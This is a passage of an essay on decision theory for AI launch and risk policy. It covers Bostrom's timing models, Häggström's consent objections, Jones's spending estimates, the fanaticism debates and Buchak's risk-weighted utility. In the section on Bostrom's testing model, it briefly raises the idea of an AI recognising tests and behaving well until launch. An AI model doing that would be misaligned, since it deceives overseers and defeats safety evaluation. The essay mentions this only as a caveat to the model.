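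The model also leaves out the possibility of waiting until a launch is safer. Bostrom's second model includes it. People die at a rate $m_0$ of 1/40 a year before the launch and $m_1$ of 1/1400 after a successful one. The risk starts at $p_0$, and safety research reduces it by a constant fraction $g$ each year. With $r = -\ln(1-g)$, the best time to wait is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+r)}{m_0-m_1}\right),$$

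or no time at all if the expression inside the brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these waits:

| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

With a starting risk of 50 percent, the wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate speed. If research reduces the risk by only 1 percent a year, people would die during the wait for very little gain in safety. At 90 percent a year, research soon removes most of the risk, so the wait is short.

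The formula balances the fall in risk against the deaths during the wait. If research reduces the risk by 10 percent a year, then in Bostrom's model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6 percent. Waiting another year would reduce it by just under two percentage points. But about 2.5 percent of people would die that year, and roughly four fifths of them would have lived to benefit from a launch, so the gain from waiting would about equal the loss.

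Bostrom calculates that if people value future years 3 percent less for each year of delay, the 8-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years, because the centuries of extra life are worth less to them. If life after the launch is also twice as good, they should launch immediately. But with the same discount, and research cutting the risk by 10 percent a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching at a risk above about 34 percent, because people who value the future more also have more reason to improve their chances of reaching it.

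The best time to pause may depend on whether researchers already have an AGI to study. In another of Bostrom's models, safety research progresses at a moderate rate until an AGI exists. It then speeds up sharply for some weeks or months, because researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. About a year of fast progress follows, then several slower years, and after that very little progress. In many versions of this model, it is best to pause for some months or a few years once the AGI exists. If the developer can also control how quickly it builds the AGI, it is often best to hurry ("swift to harbor, slow to berth", in Bostrom's words), since the most productive safety research comes afterwards.

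The advice to hurry depends on the burst of safety progress, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements. It also depends on the developer being able to pause before launch. A developer that hurries and then finds a rival two weeks behind may skip the pause that made hurrying worthwhile. It would have lost years of ordinary safety research and gained very little time with the finished system.

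Bostrom's last model adds tests. The developer doesn't know how dangerous its system is, and begins by treating seven levels of risk between 1 and 99 percent as equally likely, for an average of 50 percent. A test takes place each time research has reduced the risk by another fifth, and the system's chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. By the first test, the average risk is 40 percent. The developer should then lower its estimate to about 24 percent if the system passes, or raise it to about 64 percent if it fails. The best policy is therefore a rule for responding to test results, which does better than any fixed date.

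In Bostrom's model, a more dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. But a system that could recognise that it was being tested might behave well until its launch, and a pass would then be much weaker evidence of safety than it is in the model.

### Who counts

Bostrom's calculations include only people who are already alive. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and leaves an analysis that includes future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that including future generations is too important to postpone, since policymakers might act on the first analysis before anyone writes the second. He also thinks the narrower analysis lets Bostrom disown its reckless recommendations by saying that they only show where the person-affecting perspective leads. Bostrom does say separately that his models don't, by themselves, support any particular policy.

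To estimate how much the omission of future people matters, suppose that, without superintelligence, each living person would on average be followed by 200 others who lived for 70 years each. That adds 14,000 years of life per living person to both sides of the simplest model, and a launch that kills everyone would lose them. If superintelligence would not change those later lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 percent to about 9 percent. If it would make them twice as good, the limit is about 52 percent. But the 52 percent figure comes from comparing a launch now with no launch ever. People born in the next century would lose little from a ten-year delay and gain a lot from a safer launch, so counting them usually favours waiting.

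Supporters of a long pause often make a calculation that includes future people. Suppose that superintelligence has a 50 percent chance of turning out well if developers build it by 2034, and a 70 percent chance if they wait until 2100. A good outcome in 2034 is worth 100, a bad one is worth roughly 0, and the deaths and suffering during the wait reduce the value of a good outcome to 99. Building it by 2034 then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100, or 50, and waiting has an expected value of 0.7 × 99, or about 69. With these values, waiting would be better even if it raised the chance of success by only one percentage point.

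This calculation assumes that humanity will reach 2100 still able to build superintelligence. The advantage of waiting disappears if there is a 28 percent chance, or about 0.5 percent a year, that a war, an epidemic or a permanent ban would prevent that. The calculation also assumes that a pause would hold for 66 years and that researchers would use the time well.

Bostrom's simpler models give the opposite result with the same two probabilities. Launching in 2034 would give the average person alive that year 0.5 × 1,400 = 700 expected years. Waiting until 2100 would give about 220, because four fifths of the people alive in 2034 would die before the launch. So two people can agree on every probability and still disagree about a pause if one counts only people already alive.

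Even people alive today would want different launch dates. Suppose the starting risk is 50 percent and research reduces it by 10 percent a year. By Bostrom's formula, someone with 10 years left to live should want to wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years. Bostrom notes that people who are old, ill or poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so he thinks giving priority to the worst off favours launching sooner.

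Häggström also objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their other preferences. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he argues that it roughly cancels out, because a grandmother may want a delay for her grandchildren's sake while they may want to hurry for hers. This argument doesn't cover someone who wants humanity to continue after everyone they know is dead. Häggström thinks most people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of extinction in exchange for living to 1,000. A survey could check this, and it should include people who are dying.

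Häggström's strongest objection concerns consent. A surgeon asks the patient before operating, but a company that launches superintelligence affects everyone, including people who never agreed to it. He thinks developers should have the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though not unanimous agreement, since requiring that would amount to a ban. An expected-value calculation can include the distress of people who are overruled, but it can't easily account for the objection that nobody had the right to decide for them.

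### The price of a life

Most government agencies face smaller risks than those Bostrom considers, and they usually measure them in dollars. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies their methods to AI. American agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. This figure reflects what people would pay to reduce small risks of death, not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

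At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the country produces per person in a year. If the danger lies within the next 20 years, Jones calculates that spending about 5 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) each year on reducing it could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

Jones supports this figure with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. He acknowledges that nobody knows whether this was the right amount. The comparison is also imperfect because much of the loss came from people who saw the danger and chose to protect themselves by staying at home, while an ordinary person can't do much about a risk from an AI laboratory.

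Jones's model asks how much people should spend to prevent their own deaths, ignoring future generations. If $x$ is the amount they spend, the chance of extinction is

$$\delta(x) = (1-\varphi)\,\delta_0 + \varphi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha x},$$

where $\delta_0$ is the risk with no spending, $\varphi$ is the share of it that money could remove, and $\alpha$ measures how effective the money is. In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and money could remove half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which reduces the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent.

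In Jones's model, spending isn't always worthwhile. In the main case, people would pay about 60 percent of a year's GDP to remove all the risk that money can remove. Jones multiplies this 0.6 by the length of the period, ten years, and by the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, one half. The result is 3, and any result above 1 justifies some spending. If the initial risk were 0.1 percent instead of 1 percent, the result would be 0.3, and it would be best to spend nothing.

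Jones ran the model ten million times with different inputs, since nobody knows the right ones. The recommended spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in about 65 percent of the runs and zero in about a third. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount was "way bigger than anything we're spending now" and suggested at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year.

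The 8.1 percent figure is an average across runs. In each run, the model calculates the best amount for a society that knows how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government knows neither and has to choose one amount for all the possibilities, so its best choice could be higher or lower than the average. It could also start with a smaller programme to find out whether the spending works.

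The least certain input is the effectiveness of spending. Jones lets the share of removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate range from zero to 99 percent, and no data narrow that range. With $310 billion, the field might run out of good safety researchers or useful projects long before it ran out of money. This is a reason to doubt the larger figures, but a much weaker objection to spending more than today, because the first projects would probably be the most useful.

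At Jones's value of $10 million per life, the $1,000 billion loss in the developer's example equals 100,000 deaths, and D becomes the best option if the catastrophe would kill 600,000 people. Covid-19 killed more than seven million. If the catastrophe would be that deadly, B's extra 0.1 percentage points of risk would mean 7,000 expected deaths, which its $6 billion benefit could not justify. The staff could still defend B if they had evidence that the model would save more than 7,000 lives, but they would have to value those lives in the same way.

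In an earlier model, from 2024, Jones considered whether to use a dangerous AI at all. Suppose AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent annual chance of extinction. People should keep it running until a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption, the ratio of the growth rate to the risk. A year of life is now worth about six times annual consumption. As people get richer, life becomes more valuable to them and extra goods matter less, so they should eventually stop using the AI.

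How soon they should stop depends on how quickly the benefits of extra wealth fade. Under one common assumption, that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, they should run the AI for 40 years and accept a total risk of about 33 percent. If the benefits fade faster, so that no amount of consumption could raise well-being above a certain level, they might stop after four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4 percent. If the annual risk is 2 percent, they should never turn it on. Jones found that much larger risks could be worth taking if AI also reduced deaths from other causes, which agrees with Bostrom's result.

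### Break-even analysis

When an estimate is very uncertain, break-even analysis can be easier than estimating the value directly. The analyst finds the value at which an action's benefits equal its costs, then judges whether the true value is likely to be higher. The 62.5 percent chance at which C overtakes B and the $6,000 billion loss at which D overtakes B are both break-even points.

RAND applied this reasoning to AI risks in an October 2025 report on what would have to be true for the benefits of different kinds of prevention, mitigation and response to justify their costs. A government could ask the same question about Jones's proposal. Spending $310 billion a year for ten years would cost $3.1 trillion. There are about 340 million Americans, and at $10 million each their lives are worth $3,400 trillion. Ignoring growth and discounting, the spending would break even if it lowered the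 chance of their all dying by about 0.09 percentage points. A sceptic can use this figure without accepting Jones's estimate of the risk. They could argue against the spending by showing that no programme could reduce the risk by 0.09 points, or that the total risk is smaller than that.

A similar calculation can compare a country that moves quickly on AI with one that moves carefully. Jackson uses four scenarios to explore how the cost of AI accidents and misuse might affect countries' net benefits. He assumes that accidents will recur, based on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents". Suppose one country gains $500 billion a year from AI and loses $100 billion to accidents. A slower country that gains $450 billion does better if it keeps its accident losses below $50 billion. Its leaders can then ask whether better preparation could plausibly achieve that.

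Break-even points can create false confidence because each one holds the other estimates fixed. The 62.5 percent figure for option C applies only if the rival's earlier release adds 0.1 points of risk. If it adds 0.2 points, the repairs need a 75 percent chance of working, and if it adds 0.4 points, they must be certain to work. The staff should vary the chance of successful repairs and the rival's effect together. If C wins only when both are unusually favourable, the staff have a good reason to choose B even without knowing either number.

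### When the two theories agree

Someone who reasons from ends to means doesn't have to ignore costs. The staff could list everything they want, including the avoidance of each side effect, and give each end a weight. They could then score every option by adding up the weights, each multiplied by the chance that the option achieves that end:

$$S(A) = \sum_i w_i\,P_A(E_i)$$

Here $E_i$ is the achievement of one of their ends, $w_i$ is its weight, and $P_A(E_i)$ is its probability if they choose action $A$.

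This method gives the same ranking as expected value if the value of an outcome is the sum of the weights of the ends achieved in it. This is because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, even when the ends depend on one another. In the developer's example, the staff could give avoiding catastrophe a weight of 1,000 and add the benefits in billions of dollars, treating the benefits as certain. The options would then score 1,000, 1,002, 1,001 and 997. B still ranks first because each score is 1,000 higher than before.

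The two methods agree only if the staff can put all their ends on one scale, can estimate the probabilities, and consider the same options under both. If some ends are worth more together than apart, the staff also have to give weights to combinations of ends. For example, a cure for cancer is worth much less if a catastrophe kills the patients.

The weights also have to reflect the trade-offs the staff would actually accept. Many organisations instead rate each end by its importance out of ten. Suppose the staff give safety a 10 and the benefits a 5, with the full 5 going to the option with the largest benefit. A then scores 10 × 0.99 + 5 = 14.9, while B scores 10 × 0.996 + 3 = 12.96, so A wins. These ratings imply that avoiding a certain catastrophe is worth only $20 billion, twice A's $10 billion benefit, even though most people would think that rating safety twice as highly was cautious.

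### Where they part

Some ends may have no common scale. Suppose the staff can't decide between B and a plan that waits for the public consent Häggström wants. If the two were equal in value, adding $1 million to the benefits of B should make B better, but the staff would probably still be undecided. Philosophers take cases like this as evidence that two options can be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Standard expected-value theory doesn't allow this, because it requires an agent to be able to rank any two outcomes.

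The calculation can still help when people agree only on a range. If all the staff put the loss from a catastrophe between $1,000 billion and $5,000 billion, they can choose B without agreeing on a number. If their range extends to $10,000 billion, they can rule out A and C but can't choose between B and D. Using a single figure would give them an answer, but the answer would depend on how they had settled their disagreement about the loss.

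Means-ends deliberation doesn't solve this problem either, because a deliberator who can't compare safety with consent still has to choose. But the deliberator can look for a plan that serves both, such as giving access to vetted users while governments consult the public, and may then not need to compare them.

Comparing expected values only ranks the options already listed, and the best one may be missing. Means-ends reasoning also searches for new options. Someone who asks how to make the release safer might notice that the company can test the repairs before deciding who gets the model. Suppose it delays for six weeks to run the tests. If the repairs have worked, it releases the model to everyone, for an expected value of 8 − 3 = $5 billion. If they have failed, it gives access only to vetted users. The delay lowers the benefit of vetted access from $6 billion to $4.8 billion, in the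 same proportion as for a full release, and raises its risk to 0.5 percent, for an expected value of −$0.2 billion. The average of the two outcomes is $2.4 billion, higher than the expected value of any of the four original options.

This fifth option resembles the two-stage policy that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. It depends on a reliable test and beats B by only $0.4 billion. But the staff could not have found it by recalculating the original table.

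A defender of expected value could treat "spend another week looking for ideas" as an option and calculate its expected value too. This is sensible when people have some sense of what a search might find. An engineer who has repaired 50 safeguards can estimate how often another week produces a better design. Such an estimate is harder for someone designing the first treaty on superintelligence, because the value of the search depends on ideas that nobody has had yet. In that case, it may be better to set a deadline and look for ideas until then.

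Ends that take a long time to achieve raise a further difficulty. The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum argues that many of our ends are vague and that we pursue them through a long series of actions, so we can't judge whether an agent is rational by looking at one choice at a time. Suppose a company wants to test its models thoroughly over the next 200 working days. Skipping any one day would save money and leave the models just as thoroughly tested, as far as anyone could tell. So each day the company prefers to skip, even though it would much rather test on all 200 days than on none.

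These preferences are circular. The company prefers 199 days of testing to 200, 198 to 199, and so on down to none, but it prefers 200 to none. No set of values can represent all these preferences, so the company can't use them to calculate an expected value. On Tenenbaum's view, it can still pursue its end rationally by testing on enough days, even though no particular day is essential.

An expected-value theorist can reply that the company is wrong about the individual days. If skipping all 200 would raise the chance of a $1,000 billion catastrophe by one percentage point, the average day of testing is worth $50 million. Skipping one to save $1 million is therefore usually a bad bargain, even if nobody notices the difference. The reply is good when the end is to reduce a risk, because a risk can rise by a tiny amount. It is less convincing when the end is to be a company that people can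 trust, since there may be no exact number of broken promises at which a company stops being trustworthy.

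## Small probabilities of catastrophe and attitudes to risk

The developer's staff assumed that a catastrophe would cost the world $1 trillion. If the catastrophe is human extinction, that is far too low. At the $10 million per life that Jones uses, the deaths of eight billion people would be a loss of $80,000 trillion, not counting people who might have lived later. With a loss this large, the benefits that the staff estimated no longer affect the ranking of the actions.

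### When the loss swamps the benefits

Take option B (vetted users only), with its $6 billion benefit and 0.4 percent risk, and option D (never release), which has no benefit and carries only the risk from rivals. If $L$ is the loss in billions of dollars and $d$ is D's risk, B is better when

$$6 > (0.004 - d)\,L.$$

The staff's estimate for $d$ was 0.3 percent, which makes D better once the loss is above $6,000 billion. But suppose they aren't sure of $d$. When the loss is $80 million billion, a $6 billion benefit can make up for a difference in risk of only about one in 13 million. So unless the two risks are almost exactly equal, D is better if its risk is below 0.4 percent, and otherwise B is. This would also be true if the benefit were $1 billion or $60 billion.

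Nobody can measure D's risk that precisely. The staff would need tens of thousands of comparable decisions of each kind to tell a 0.3 percent risk from a 0.4 percent one by counting disasters. One engineer might put the risk from rivals at 0.39 percent and another at 0.41 percent. Both would say "about 0.4 percent", yet one should never release the model and the other should release it to vetted users.

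The arithmetic is correct. If eight billion lives are at stake, 0.1 percentage points of risk means eight million expected deaths, and $6 billion is trivial by comparison. But the staff would be wrong to present the resulting choice as a confident one. They would do better to find out which rivals would take the customers they turn away, and how careful those rivals are, than to keep arguing about revenue.

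### Fanaticism

A risk of 0.4 percent is small but ordinary. Expected value gives much stranger advice when the probability is minute. Suppose the developer gets an anonymous email claiming that releasing its model will cause 10⁴⁰ conscious beings to be tortured in a hidden computer, and the staff think the claim has a one in 10²⁰ chance of being true. The expected number of victims is then 10²⁰, more than ten billion times the number of people alive, so preventing the torture would seem to outweigh every other consideration. If the staff thought the claim even less likely, the sender could make up for it by claiming more victims.

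Philosophers call the general view behind this advice fanaticism. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines it as the view that for any probability above zero and any finite good, there is some larger good for which a gamble at that probability is better than getting the first good for certain. His main example is a donor with $2,000. She can pay for bednets that are certain to save one person from malaria, or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter that may be common in the far future. There is a minute chance that her gift would make the research succeed and allow infinitely many happy lives. Even if that chance is one in 10¹⁰⁰, she should fund the research according to expected-value theory.

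Most people find this absurd. Wilkinson thinks we should distrust that reaction, because people are bad at judging small probabilities. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one in a million chance. In other experiments, many people thought an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm was no worse than a safe one, or would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason not to dismiss a 1 percent risk from AI. They are weaker evidence against dismissing a probability of one in 10¹⁰⁰, which can be reasonable to ignore even if 1 percent is not.

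He also gives four arguments that don't assume expected-value theory. One begins with saving a single life for certain. It seems better to save ten billion lives with a probability of 0.999999, better still to save vastly more lives with a slightly lower probability, and so on. If each step is an improvement, the last option is better than the first, even though its chance of saving anybody can be as small as one likes.

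Another argument is a dilemma. Suppose someone would not give up saving 1,000 lives for certain for a one in a billion chance of saving any number of people. If they would give up saving one life for certain for such a chance, they rank a sure thing and a gamble one way when the stakes are small and the opposite way when the number of lives in each outcome is 1,000 times larger, though the structure of the choice is the same. If they would not, then even the smallest certain good is better than every gamble at those odds. There must then be two probabilities between one in a billion and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that a vast benefit at the lower probability is no better than a trivial benefit at the higher one.

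The last two arguments concern events that nobody can now affect. Wilkinson shows that someone who rejects fanaticism must let what happened in ancient Egypt affect how she donates $2,000 today, though it should make no difference. If she is uncertain enough about how much good and bad the past contained, adding that uncertainty to both of her options can make the gamble at least as likely as the safe option to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. Under almost every theory of choice, she should then take the gamble. Yet she would have to do so knowing that if she studied history until her uncertainty was gone, she would prefer the safe option whatever she discovered.

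The Egyptian argument needs a great deal of uncertainty about the past. In Wilkinson's construction, the donor's beliefs about the past follow a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve but puts much more weight on extreme values. For a one-in-a-million chance to beat saving one life for certain, a scale of a million lives is enough, and that is plausible for the whole of ancient history. A chance of one in 10²⁰ needs a scale of 10²⁰ lives, and no civilisation on Earth was that large, so the argument would have to include distant galaxies. It is therefore better at showing that we shouldn't ignore one-in-a-million chances than at defending the anonymous email. Other philosophers have disputed its premises, and Wilkinson has since defended them in *Egyptology and Fanaticism*.

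### The devil's offer

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, illustrate the problem with a story. A dying woman has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that works with probability 0.999, and she accepts. He then offers 100 years at 0.999², then 1,000 years at 0.999³, and so on, each trade multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades she has a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and she dies that night.

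Each trade looked good, but the whole series was terrible. Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory about the value of gambles has to accept one of three unattractive conclusions:

- It can be reckless and approve of the whole series. This is nearly the same as fanaticism.
- It can be timid, and refuse at least one trade in which a slightly smaller chance would buy an enormously larger prize.
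- It can deny transitivity, the principle that if one option is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third.

Wilkinson concludes from the problems with timidity that we should accept fanaticism. Beckstead and Thomas find serious problems with fanaticism as well. One arises in the St Petersburg gamble, which yields 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 units with probability 1/4, 8 units with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Its expected value is infinite, so it is better than any prize it could yield. Someone who played it should therefore wish to give back whatever they won, even a million units, and play again. Beckstead and Thomas show that, given some very weak assumptions, every reckless theory leads to a gamble like this, even if the theory doesn't use expected value.

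A reckless agent also becomes obsessed with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats any sure good, then the same chance of an infinite prize does too. If somebody suggested that superintelligence might make life literally endless, such an agent would stop comparing ordinary catastrophes and compare only the chances of infinite outcomes, about which nobody has any evidence.

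### Two ways out

Someone who wants to resist the anonymous email can ignore tiny probabilities or put a limit on how much an outcome can matter.

The simplest version of the first escape treats every outcome below some probability as impossible. It fails because an outcome's probability depends on how finely we describe it. "A catastrophe" may have a 1 percent chance, but "a catastrophe that begins in Lyon at 3:14 on a Tuesday" has a far smaller one. If we divide any outcome into enough detailed versions, each falls below the threshold and we can ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by ignoring only the tails, except to break ties. The tails are the very best outcomes, whose combined probability is below the threshold, and the very worst outcomes, whose combined probability is also below it.

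The repaired rule still treats probabilities just above and just below the threshold very differently. If the threshold is one in 100,000, saving 10⁸⁰ lives with a probability just below it is no better than saving one life with a probability just above it. The rule also gives full weight to a chance of 1.1 in 100,000, so it permits some long shots that are hardly less odd than the ones it forbids. In AI policy, a threshold is easy to abuse. If 1,000 companies each release a model with a one in 110,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, every company can ignore its own risk, though together they create a risk of about 0.9 percent.

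The second escape gives utility an upper and a lower limit. Once an outcome is close to a limit, making it bigger hardly changes its utility, so nobody can win an argument just by adding zeros to the payoff. But with an upper limit, the value of helping people today depends on how much good the universe already contains. If there have been enough happy civilisations in remote galaxies, ending extreme poverty on Earth would be close to worthless. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide a horrible past. In that utopia, a policy that modestly benefits everybody alive could be worse than one that benefits a few people and works only if the conspiracy theory is true, because benefits add much utility only if the past was bad enough to keep the world well below the upper limit.

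A lower limit on how bad an outcome can be is even harder to accept, and it would apply in a catastrophe. Suppose that the deaths of four billion people are already 99 percent as bad as anything could be. A government with this view would prefer a 90 percent chance that all eight billion people die to the certainty that four billion do, because 90 percent of the maximum badness is less than 99 percent of it. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that there is such a limit, because additional years of suffering don't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of suffering.

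There may be a middle position. According to *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks that sceptics should decline to rank the options in some of these cases, so that taking the long shot is neither required nor forbidden. The staff could then delete the email without having to say exactly where long shots stop counting, but they could not criticise a colleague who obeyed it.

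### Is the risk from AI tiny?

People who worry about AI often reply that none of this applies to their argument, because it doesn't depend on minute probabilities. Published estimates of the total risk support them. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that AI had a 10 percent chance of destroying humanity's long-term potential within a century. In 2021 Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put a similar risk at more than 10 percent by 2070. The median answer in a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers was a 5 percent chance of extinction or permanent and severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley collect these figures in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* and say their own estimate is closer to Ord's.

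These estimates predate the AI systems now in use, and they were rough even when they were new. In an earlier survey, researchers' answers about when AI would match human workers had varied implausibly with small changes in wording. But correcting for bad wording could not reduce 5 or 10 percent to one in 10²⁰. Someone who thinks the total risk is negligible needs an argument about how AI works, and can't rely on a general rule for ignoring small probabilities.

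An agent chooses among actions, however, and a single action may change the total risk very little. If 10,000 people work on AI safety for a decade and together lower the risk by one percentage point, each of them lowers it by one in a million on average. A sceptic could accept the 10 percent figure and still call a young researcher fanatical for giving up a medical career to gain a one in a million chance of preventing a catastrophe.

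A probability of one in a million is far larger than the probabilities in the philosophers' examples, and people often act on smaller ones. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, a risk of roughly one in three million per person per day. Wearing a seat belt removes only part of that risk, but it is still sensible because it takes little effort and the daily risks add up to about 1 percent over a lifetime. The researcher's sacrifice is larger, but so is the number of people she might save. If a catastrophe would kill eight billion people, reducing its probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives in expectation, which is more than all but a few doctors save.

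If a rule to ignore tiny probabilities applies to the difference she makes, her one-in-a-million chance falls below a threshold of one in 100,000, and she should become a doctor. If the rule applies to what happens in the world, as Beckstead and Thomas's version does, the catastrophe has a probability of about 10 percent whichever career she chooses. That is far above the threshold, so the small change she makes counts in full. The second reading seems better, because under the first, all 10,000 researchers could correctly decide that their work was pointless, and the catastrophe would become a percentage point more likely.

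### Small chances of backfire

Enormous stakes magnify the importance of a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe as much as that of a tiny chance of preventing one. Suppose the researcher's work has a two in a million chance of preventing the catastrophe and a one in a million chance of bringing it about, perhaps because a careless laboratory uses her results to build powerful systems sooner. With stakes this large, the net effect still looks extremely good. But if either estimate could be wrong by a factor of three, she doesn't know whether her work makes the catastrophe more or less likely. Higher stakes don't resolve this uncertainty, because they multiply the expected benefit and the expected harm by the same amount.

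The anonymous email has the same weakness. There is some minute chance that deleting the model would cause 10⁴⁰ beings to suffer, and the staff have no reason to think this less likely than what the email claims. This is a good practical reason to ignore such emails, but it doesn't refute fanaticism, because sometimes there will be a little evidence on one side. A fanatic would have to search for that evidence and act on it, however weak it was.

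The same test applies to both sides of the argument about a pause. A campaigner who says that even a one in 10,000 chance of averting extinction justifies a ban has to consider whether the ban has the same chance of driving the work into secret military laboratories. Someone who wants to race ahead in case superintelligence could prevent a nuclear war has to consider whether racing might start one. Because the stakes are so large on both sides, their size can't settle either choice, which depends instead on evidence about whether the action raises or lowers the risk. That evidence is better for some actions than others. An outside test that finds a fault before release very probably lowers the risk, but it is much harder to tell whether a public campaign or a threat to sabotage a rival will raise or lower it.

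### The weight of the worst outcome

Many people would be more cautious than maximizing expected value requires, even if they were sure of all the probabilities. Orthodox theorists consider this irrational because they think that averaging is the only rational way to combine the values of outcomes with their probabilities. Buchak argues in *Risk and Rationality* that it is one of several rational ways.

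On Buchak's view, an agent choosing a means to its ends has to decide how much it values each outcome, how likely each action is to produce it, and how far it will accept a chance of something worse in exchange for a chance of something better. Orthodox theory excludes the third decision. It evaluates outcomes one at a time, so it can't take account of features of the whole gamble, such as how bad the worst result would be. She thinks two people with the same values and beliefs can rationally choose differently because one of them cares more about that worst result.

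Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality* describes the calculation as a series of additions, each weighted according to the chance of doing at least that well. One starts with the utility of the worst outcome, adds the weighted gain from reaching the second worst, and continues up to the best. With only two outcomes, this is

$$REU = u_{\text{worst}} + r(p)\,(u_{\text{best}} - u_{\text{worst}}),$$

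where $p$ is the chance of the better outcome. The function $r$ is the agent's attitude to risk. It rises from 0 when $p$ is 0 to 1 when $p$ is 1. If $r(p) = p$, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If $r(p) = p^2$, the agent is cautious, and a one in two chance of the better outcome gets a weight of only one quarter.

The staff can apply this to their four options, with the loss back at $1,000 billion. For B, the better outcome is worth 6 and has a probability of 0.996. The worse outcome is worth 6 − 1,000 = −994. B's score is −994 + 0.996² × 1,000, or about −2.0.

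| Option | Expected value | Risk-weighted value, $r(p)=p^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: release now | 0 | −9.9 |
| B: vetted users only | 2 | −2.0 |
| C: delay six weeks | 1 | −6.0 |
| D: never release | −3 | −6.0 |

B is still the best option, and its lead over C has grown from 1 to about 4. Immediate release has dropped from third place to last. C and a coin toss between A and B had the same expected value, but the toss now scores lower, at about −6.9, because a cautious company prefers a certain benefit of 8 to an even chance of 6 or 10.

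For small risks, squaring the chance of safety has nearly the same effect as doubling the chance of catastrophe. B's 0.4 percent chance of catastrophe gets a weight of about 0.8 percent, so the loss at which D overtakes B halves, from $6,000 billion to about $3,000 billion. To make D the best option at a loss of $1,000 billion, the staff would have to be much more cautious and replace the square with a power of just over 6. As the power rises without limit, the agent comes to consider only the worst possible outcome, a rule called maximin.

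Buchak's theory doesn't remove the difficulties with enormous stakes. Once the loss is large enough, B is still better than D if D's risk is above 0.4 percent and worse if it is below, whatever the shape of $r$. The theory also doesn't rule out fanaticism, as Beckstead and Thomas point out. Under $r(p) = p^2$, a one in a million chance of a vast gain gets a weight of only one in a trillion, but if utility has no upper limit, an even vaster gain can offset the lower weight.

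Caution can also work against safety. The formula gives the most weight to improvements when disaster is unlikely. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent values each small reduction at almost twice what an orthodox agent would. For someone who thinks catastrophe is 95 percent likely, reducing the risk to 94 percent raises the weight on survival from 0.05² to 0.06², an increase of only 0.0011, while an orthodox agent would count the full 0.01. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares hold a view close to this one, since they regard superintelligence as almost certain doom. A pessimist with this attitude to risk would therefore do less for a small chance of survival than an orthodox pessimist would. People who cite caution as a reason to back long-shot safety plans should check whether they think catastrophe is so likely that caution counts against those plans.

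### Is it rational to be that cautious?

Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that orthodox theory can accommodate every preference that Buchak's theory allows. It can, for example, count the risk as part of the outcome, so that "safe after a reckless gamble" is worth less than "safe after a careful choice". Rachael Briggs objects that people who follow Buchak's rule lose a useful way of simplifying their decisions. Both conclude that only agents who maximize expected utility are rational.

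An example shows what Briggs is worried about. Suppose the developer can launch a product that is equally likely to gain $250 million or lose $100 million. With $r(p) = p^2$, the launch scores −100 + 0.25 × 350 = −12.5, so the developer should refuse. Now suppose it can launch two such products with independent outcomes. Together, they have a 1 in 4 chance of gaining $500 million, an even chance of gaining $150 million and a 1 in 4 chance of losing $200 million. The pair scores 18.75, so the developer should launch both. Whether it should launch anything therefore depends on whether its directors consider the products together or separately. A developer that maximized expected value would reach the same answer either way.

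In *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, Buchak maintains that neither argument succeeds, though she grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her view. She still holds that risk-weighted agents are rational and that orthodox theory can't capture their preferences. Her dispute with Pettigrew matters less to the staff than it seems, because if he is right, a cautious company can be rational on the orthodox theory, provided it includes its dislike of risk in its utilities. On either view the staff have to say how cautious they are, and they should do this before they see which option that level of caution favours.

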